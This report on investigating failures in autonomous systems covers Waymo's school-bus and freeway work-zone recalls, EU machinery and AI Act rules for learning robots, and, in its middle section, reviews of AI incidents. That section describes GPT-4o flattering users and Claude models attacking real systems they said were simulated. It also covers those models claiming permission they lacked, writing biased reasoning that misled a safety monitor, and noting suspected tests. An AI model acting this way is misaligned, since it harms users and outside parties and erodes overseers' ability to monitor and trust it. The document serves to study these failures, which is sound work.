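### The repair and the incidents after it

The August release was in wide use by mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers later identified this as the first known case.

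A news report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The car had first stopped, then driven around the front of a school bus near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week and that the regulator thought other such incidents were very likely to have happened.

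Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a repair without waiting for the next scheduled update. Waymo told NHTSA that it installed the repaired software in stages between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation". The software no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

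Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 driving systems. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. The company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed that the problem was solved. Cameras on all 519 of its buses let it detect violations that might otherwise go unreported. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) describes a letter of 20 November in which the district's lawyer listed five violations since 5 November, when Waymo reported that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and the company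 declined.

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than they seem, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had developed a suitable repair and would file a recall (Topka, 2025). By then, every affected car had been running the repaired software for a week.

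This explanation does not apply to later incidents. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, an Austin school official cites a 1 December incident, two weeks after the repair was complete, as evidence that the programming changes had not solved the problem.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in all.

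Four hours of testing is too little to rule out a rare fault. The original fault also depended on the car calculating that it was blocking a priority vehicle, which may seldom happen in a nearly empty parking lot. A better test would recreate the traffic around the buses in the known incidents, then vary it.

### A car that stopped and asked

At least one later violation had a cause outside the part of the software Waymo had repaired. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

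On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who can advise the cars. The assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

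The car might have passed a test of the driving software alone up to the assistant's reply, because it had stopped and asked for help. Waymo could reduce the risk by making the software better at recognizing the bus's signals, giving the assistant a clearer view, or making the car wait despite a "No" when its own cameras show flashing red lights. To choose between these repairs, an inspector would need a record of the question, the images the assistant saw and the answer.

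Hafezizadeh also said that some cars did not stop before approaching a bus. Waymo's recall report describes a different fault, in which cars had stopped or were stopping when they drove on. Remnants of the old fault, separate faults and human mistakes may therefore all have contributed to the incidents after the repair.

### The federal inquiry into the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry is meant to determine whether the repair was adequate and why incidents continued. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair.

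The repair may still have made the cars safer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars illegally passed ten buses a week before the repair and six a week afterwards. Nine weeks at the old rate gives 90 incidents and 16 school weeks at the new rate gives 96, so most incidents would come after the repair even though it cut the rate by 40%. A growing fleet and closer attention from schools would raise the later count further.

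Still, if the repair had worked as Waymo expected, there should have been few incidents afterward. The majority is good evidence that cars kept passing stopped buses, whether or not the rate changed.

The size of the problem is hard to judge from outside because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator's public summary marks the total counts as confidential. The summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the district had documented 19 violations by late November 2025. Bot Mutiny also notes that opening an inquiry does not mean the regulator has found that the repair failed.

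Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have fixed what the November repair did not. But schools close for the summer, and a count of citations leaves out any violation that no camera or police officer recorded. NHTSA could check the claim against the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered in that time.

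### Thirteen entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into closed work zones 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, describes two different sets of events.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area left the open lane and drove between cones into closed lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, recalls in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

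Waymo said that in the Bay Area entries, its software might have failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The report joins these explanations with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell how many cars had each problem. An engineer would need to know this, because better cone recognition would not help a car that recognises the cones but still drives between them.

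Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, as one would expect when many cars with the same software meet the same closure. The seven Waymo cars may have repeated a single mistake, whereas 13 human drivers who entered a work zone would probably have made separate ones. A few weeks without an entry may therefore mean only that the fleet met no closures of the kind that cause the mistake.

Waymo traced the school-bus fault to the August release, so an inspector could find it by comparing that release with the previous one. The freeway recall, however, covers systems with production dates back to March 2022 and does not identify a particular update as the cause. If the weakness was already in the older software and became apparent when Waymo started driving on freeways, comparing two releases might reveal nothing.

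### The return to freeways

Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. A company safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 systems, and Parks counts it as the sixth of Waymo's fleet in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

Waymo promised software improvements in the June report but did not describe a finished repair. It gave the details on 2 July in an amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Between 16 and 29 June, all driverless cars had received new software that was better at recognising freeway work zones and gave them more weight compared with other hazards. The software also slowed the car when there were signs that the car might already be in a work zone. Apart from the software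 changes, Waymo improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone.

Slowing down is a useful second layer of protection because it can reduce the harm if a car enters a work zone despite the other measures. But it is weaker than NASA's limits on the F-15's network because it still relies on the software detecting something that suggests a work zone.

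The dates for Waymo's return to freeways differ because they refer to different stages. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, before every car had the update. Riders began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The company said it had updated the software, run simulations and done tests during the break, and would bring the service back gradually while watching it closely.

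A gradual return exposes fewer people to a repair that does not work, but it produces evidence slowly because a small number of cars will encounter few closures.

### Eleven more entries

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and another three times on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes these figures from recall 26E086, which Waymo filed on 19 November for all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

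Waymo had tried to prevent the last three entries. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article about the same recall report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, says that the company limited where its cars could operate on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes. After the entries of 9 November, it added further limits over the next two days.

| Waymo's measure in 2026 | Entries reported afterwards |
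|---|---|
| April: temporary limits on freeway driving, then better awareness of closures | 7 on 18 May |
| 19 May to late July: freeway rides suspended, software updated | 8 between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November: new limits on where cars could operate | 3 on 9 November |
| 10–11 November: further limits | None reported |

The table shows that none of the first three measures removed the problem, though each may have reduced it. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, and it added freeway service in Austin in September, so the cars may have met more closures in autumn than in spring.

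Accounts appear to conflict over when three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the date as 5 November, the day before a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers also places an entry by three cars one day before that encounter, but the recall report dates three entries into closures to 9 November.

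These dates are consistent if they describe two groups of three cars, with the Burlingame cars among the eight entries up to 6 November and the other three entering on 9 November. They could also be the same three cars, if the press misdated the Burlingame entry, but 5 November is the better-supported date. The total is 11 either way, and the 9 November entries came after Waymo's new limits.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for cars that failed to keep following a police officer's traffic directions. In May, a car had stopped at an officer's signal. Other vehicles then blocked its cameras' view of the officer, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished repairing the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. At the end of November, the company had only a temporary remedy for the problem with closed freeway lanes,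 which was to keep driverless cars off freeways.

### What California requires

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It judged that the repeated entries into active work zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the November events came after both an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed similar events in May.

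The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its fixes work. CBS News reports that the company must give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then review the corrections and decide whether freeway driving can resume. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes the same conditions. Potter adds that the DMV has given no timetable.

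The DMV has not publicly set a number of test miles or closures, or a maximum error rate. This lets the regulator respond to what it learns, but makes its eventual decision harder for outsiders to check. Waymo had already improved and tested its software after the spring entries. To be convincing, new evidence would have to show why those tests did not predict the autumn entries.

Tests with a specialist behind the wheel are safer for road workers, but they need careful scoring. If the specialist takes over 50 metres before the cones, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped by itself. Engineers can simulate the rest of the drive, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. Counting every takeover as a success for the car would make the repair look better than it is.

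### Crash rates and a growing fleet

Waymo can reasonably argue that these incidents make its cars look more dangerous than they are. It reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 times its cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. It also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers.

A report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provides evidence beyond Waymo's own figures. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the report found a crash rate in Phoenix 76% below that of human drivers. The institute's researchers warned that such comparisons are difficult because humans and driverless cars are subject to different reporting rules.

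Human drivers are also bad at stopping for school buses. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, compared with 24 by Waymo cars from the start of the school year to mid-January. The counts aren't a fair comparison without knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, but the human total makes it plausible that a Waymo car is no worse than the average driver.

Waymo's fleet is also growing quickly. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company had added 771 vehicles in Texas in six months. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, and in December it opened the service to teenagers in six more cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

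A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its cars become safer. A fleet that drives one million miles at a rate of four crashes per million miles has four crashes. If it then drives four million miles at three crashes per million, it has 12. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo cars tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the Los Angeles Times found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

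A low crash rate is important evidence about overall danger, but a poor way to find a particular fault. When Waymo recalled its cars over the freeway entries, federal data listed four incidents on or near freeways around Phoenix. None involved a work zone, even though six cars had entered closed work zones there in April. An inspector who looked only at those four incidents would have had no reason to examine how the cars handled closures.

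The possible harm also depends on who is nearby. A car that enters empty work zones without hurting anyone could still kill a worker in an occupied one. There were no collisions in the 11 entries, but we can infer little from that about the chance of a serious injury in the next one.

### What Waymo has not published

Waymo's report on the school-bus repair refers to "successful validation" without describing the tests. The tests may have left out the situations that later caused trouble, or included too few of them to reveal an intermittent fault. The repair may also have worked as tested while other faults caused the later incidents. The public records are consistent with all of these explanations, both for this repair and for the simulations and tests before the return to freeways.

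NHTSA has asked Waymo for evidence that could help separate them. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, the agency asks for every test and simulation related to the school-bus incidents, with the measures and criteria Waymo used and the results. It also asks how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number for the periods before and after the repair, NHTSA could compare failure rates instead of counts.

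For each incident, the letter requests the exact software version and video starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation. It also requests a brief explanation of the software's decision and a reconstruction showing the car's planned path alongside the predicted paths of other road users. These records could show whether the original fault remained after the repair. If, just before the car moved, the software again calculated that the car was blocking a bus, the repair was probably incomplete. If it did not, engineers would have to check other possible causes, such as the software's recognition of the bus's signals or a remote assistant's reply.

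NHTSA also asked Waymo about every relevant change to the system since March 2020, including the versions before and after each change and whether Waymo had withdrawn the older one. With such a list, an engineer could replay one incident on successive versions and find which one first showed the behaviour. The picking arm's operator could do the same with archived checkpoints if the learner saved them often enough during the two weeks.

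## Investigations of language-model systems after faulty behaviour

Developers of language models can easily replay the same incident on successive versions of a model. They have the weights, a saved transcript contains nearly everything the model received, and they can restart the model from any point in the transcript as often as they like. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published detailed reviews of their own failures, which robot makers seldom do.

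### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Developers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

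OpenAI checks each update before release. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions to measure personality and skills such as maths and coding. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which they call a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a release, but at the time they mostly tested for harm by malicious users. For the most advanced models, OpenAI adds tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks. It runs an A/B test only after the safety checks, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with other users'.

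The April update generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet turned that work into release checks. The company weighed the good results against a few experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

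The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings even if its answers are no better. The picking arm could have the same problem if its learner counted a pick as successful whenever a scale under the box registered the right weight. An arm that had learned to drop cartons from a height would then pass a test that used the same scale.

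OpenAI at first blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It later said that several changes, including the new ratings reward, adjustments to memory, and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment to confirm it. With three changes, engineers could train three more versions, each leaving out one change, or six to cover every remaining combination. Model diffing might have revealed the sycophancy before release, but it would not have shown which change was responsible.

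By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It committed to blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B test results look good and testers' judgement is the only evidence against the update. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The rules don't specify how much unease among testers is enough to stop a release.

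### Models that treated real systems as simulated

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth, involving Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. The fourth, found later, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

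To find the cases, investigators first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model received, wrote and did, but the search missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered it while collecting transcripts for METR, a research organisation that had agreed to investigate independently. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%.

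When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements.

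### How Anthropic tested the models' reading of the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about ambiguous evidence, investigators showed separate copies of the model each output it had received during the incident, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning had clearly done so only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the rest.

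Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because investigators asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the subject unprompted. It had also been told in its instructions that there was no internet access, so some scepticism was reasonable.

The research model provides a fairer comparison because it spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, it labelled 31% of the evidence from that stretch as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% as real. When investigators later suggested that it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

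Investigators also edited the original transcripts and restarted the models from points after the edits. If changing the evidence changes a model's actions, the evidence probably influenced those actions.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, much as without the edit |
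| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that a host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Acted on the real target in 67%, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target system that access was not permitted | Acted on it in 23%, almost always only reading data |
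| Opus 4.7 | An explicit prohibition in the instructions | Never acted on it |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Never stopped, compared with stopping in 5.5% without the edit |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Always stopped |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the added signs increased how often it wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but had no clear effect on what it did. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise included it, so evidence about permission changed what it did. The two models therefore need different repairs, although their actions looked similar.

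Reruns also showed that Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it had started. When investigators inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise immediately before its next step, it stopped in 90% of reruns. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped in only 40%.

The research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company, but this is less reassuring than it looks in the transcript, because in reruns from that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each ten-action stretch carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 90% chance of stopping within about 400 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

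### Written reasoning, questions and activations

The models' written reasoning gave investigators most of their initial hypotheses, but it could mislead. When Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. It would therefore help investigators to review the actions both with and without the model's explanation.

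Investigators also paused transcripts and inserted questions. Shortly after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers, but it almost never did so by the time it carried out the plan. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer would stay private. Opus 4.7 claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had granted it. Because the wording of a question changed the answers, such questions are better for exposing contradictions than for establishing what a model believes.

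Anthropic learned little more from reading Mythos 5's activations with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and the descriptions for 44 of these actions contained a signal that the surroundings were real. The descriptions can include invented details, and Anthropic treats the results as only weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts.

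A second team, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), investigated Mythos 5 after a separate incident in July during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often attacked in simulated replicas even where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

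The two teams' reruns of the July incident seem to give different results on whether warnings work. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn of harm before the attack began, the share of reruns in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence that real people were involved raised the share in which it stopped from 2% to only 5%. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI made similar edits to a summary of the model's progress and saw no fall in attacks. The wording or the starting point may explain the difference, so one set of reruns is weak evidence that a warning works.

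### What Anthropic could not determine

Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 was aware that its reasoning was biased, and found no single cause of the bias in its training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late, so reinforcement learning did not obviously encourage them. Adding more exercises that reward a model for accepting limits reduced the problem. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, a checkpoint trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

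Anthropic also could not tell how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every run where a model caused severe harm, it had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. This was true, so these runs are poor evidence of how the models would behave in a real setting.

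Test awareness may be a growing problem. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes later tests in which four recent models rarely misused material outside their permitted area. Their output mentioned the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for two older models. The researchers could not tell whether the models were cautious because they treated the scenarios as tests or because of their training.

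### Comparing versions and testing unusual settings

The GPT-4o failure arose between one version and the next. Ordinary conversations with the old and new models could have revealed it if someone had scored them for flattery, and restoring the old version solved the immediate problem. Anthropic's incidents involved several models and occurred in an unusual setting, an exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution. Its release tests had never included such an exercise. As with Waymo's freeway entries, comparing two versions may reveal nothing if both have the weakness, and restoring the earlier one would not help.

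Before release, Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5, one trained on early exercises in accepting limits and one trained without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, and now considers the choice a mistake. At OpenAI, too, people liked using the version with the weak warning sign. If the picking arm's new checkpoint did slightly worse than the old one, that would be a reason for more testing, especially if the staff preferred the new one.

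### What a robot maker could copy

Much of this needs no special access to a language model. A robot maker can keep complete logs, widen its search when it finds a missed case, and delay a release when a tester is uneasy until someone has run a targeted test. It can also invite outside investigators. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

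Some edited reruns take little effort with robots too. An engineer can take the last image before the picking arm crushed a carton, replace the carton in it with a sturdier one, and compare the movements the stopped policy would command for the two images. If the policy also uses earlier images or a stored memory, the engineer can run it with and without that history to see whether the history changed its response. To test persistence, testers could also place a dummy hand in the bin before the arm starts reaching, then repeat the test with the hand appearing halfway through. This test needs a separate means of stopping the arm.

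Longer reruns are harder. Anthropic could exactly restore the text before an action and have another Claude model simulate the replies that followed. The arm's engineers would need a simulator that accurately reproduces a slipping carton, or staff who can put a real carton back in the same half-open grip. Measuring a 5.5% stopping rate to within three percentage points takes about 220 reruns. Testing seven edits this precisely would take more than 1,500 reruns, or about 26 hours at one a minute, not counting the time to reset the scene.

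A policy that outputs only movements cannot answer questions or write out its reasoning. Its engineers would have to rely on the logs, edited images and physical tests, and could use activations only where an intervention has confirmed what a reading means.

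## Rules and criteria for reactivation

After engineers have inspected the picking arm, someone has to decide whether it may run again. Laws on machines, medical devices and driverless cars settle part of this decision. They differ in which changes require a new check, what evidence the company must produce and who judges it. None of them requires anyone to interpret a network's weights or activations, so most of the methods in the earlier sections are voluntary.

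### Europe's machinery law

If the warehouse is in the European Union, the arm still comes under a 2006 machinery directive in December 2026. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces that directive on 20 January 2027. Industry representatives asked for more time in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), partly because they feared that people would interpret the new provisions in different ways. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but did not change the starting date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows workplace risks, gave the same date in August.

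Under the regulation, the manufacturer of an ordinary robot arm assesses the arm's safety itself. If a system that learns has a safety function, meaning that it protects people from a risk that could grow if the system failed, a notified body must take part in the assessment. A notified body is an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. When the learned safety system is built into a machine, the stricter procedure covers only that system.

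Two robot arms with identical networks can require different checks. If a laser scanner stops the arm whenever a hand enters the bin, the network only picks cartons and needs no outside assessment. If the manufacturer relies on the network to detect the hand, an independent notified body must be involved. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep protection out of the learned network, which is sound engineering, but it also means the largest and least understood part of the arm may never be independently assessed.

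### When learning counts as a modification

A machine already in use needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Union defines this as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety controls, or further measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

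The arm might learn to save a second by swinging cartons over the edge of the bin, through a space where packers put their hands. If the manufacturer planned for wider swings, this is not a substantial modification. If nobody foresaw them, and the operator has to add a light barrier and rewire the safety controls, it probably is. If the operator can instead protect the packers by moving their table, the change seems to fall outside the definition, although the danger was the same.

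Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, including the new assessment. This rule works well when a company installs a different program, but the arm learned to swing wide without anyone deliberately teaching it. The operator who switched learning on and the manufacturer whose software produced the new weights could each hold the other responsible. An official guide that covers substantial modification may help, but work on it was still under way in April 2026, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from CECE, Europe's construction equipment association.

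A manufacturer that declares it planned for the arm to learn must still include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the intended changes in behaviour. The introductory explanations in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) extend this to future software updates that the manufacturer foresees. Most of the legal check on planned learning therefore happens before the machine goes on sale, when nobody has yet seen what it will learn.

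The same explanations exclude repairs and maintenance that leave the machine's compliance unaffected. Restoring the approved checkpoint would probably count as a repair. It is less clear whether training the arm further to remove a fault would count, because that can also change other behaviour.

A manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities. No public authority has to approve the arm's return to work in advance, but an authority can demand the evidence later.

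### Limits, logs and access to the software

The European Union's most direct rule for learning machines is that the control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Engineers can define a movement space as a region around the arm and have a separate controller enforce it. A task space is harder to define, because a robot that drops cartons into a box from a height is still packing them, but may not be doing it the way the manufacturer intended.

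Control systems must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes made while the machine learns. Taken literally, this would require a manufacturer to know which changes to a VLA's billions of weights are dangerous, which nobody can work out. A more practical way to comply is to limit the robot's speed, force and reach with controls outside the network, so that a bad change cannot produce a dangerous movement.

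The regulation requires less logging than an inspector would like. The machine must be able to log each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years after the upload. For software-based safety systems in learning machines, manufacturers must also make it possible to record safety-related decisions and must keep the data for one year. If the picking policy has no safety function, these rules may not cover its checkpoints. Even if they did, a list of version numbers would not be enough to restore an old version.

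Another, broader provision requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration, which should include a change to the scaling ranges for the arm's joints. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily available at all times.

National authorities can ask for the source code or "programming logic" of safety software if they need it to check compliance. However, the regulation defines source code as software written in a human-readable programming language, which does not include a file of weights. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's documentation must, where appropriate, describe the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how engineers developed and tested it. An authority may therefore have detailed information about the network's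 training but still know very little about what the network learned.

The regulation's rules on restarting aim to prevent unexpected movement, and do not require the operator to show that the cause of a stop has gone. After any stop, a person must normally restart the machine by deliberately operating a control, although an automatic machine may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Releasing an emergency stop button must not set the machine moving. The regulation also requires that a machine not drop what it is holding, which matters for an arm whose only fallback is to stop with a heavy carton in its gripper.

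### The AI Act and its postponement

A second European law, the AI Act of 2024, was due to add its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

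Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the subjects these must cover, including risk management, training data, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. EUROGIP points out that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation will apply without them for up to 18 months.

Technical standards do not yet fill this gap. Manufacturers can show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation by following official standards, called harmonised standards, but according to EUROGIP, none existed for AI in August 2026. A manufacturer that follows the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, would therefore still have to show separately that a learning system meets the law. Until the Regulation has harmonised standards for AI, the manufacturer may use those written for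 the AI Act.

The AI Act addresses continued learning more directly than the Machinery Regulation. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a change that its provider did not foresee in the first assessment, if the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not require a new assessment. An unforeseen change that breaks compliance does, even if nobody has to add a guard. This test would cover some cases that the machinery definition leaves out. But the Commission is not required to carry over the article that contains it, so the picking arm may remain under the narrower machinery test.

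The act as adopted in 2024 also goes further than the machinery law on access. In some assessments, a notified body can request and examine the trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking compliance have failed, but the act gives it no method for interpreting them.

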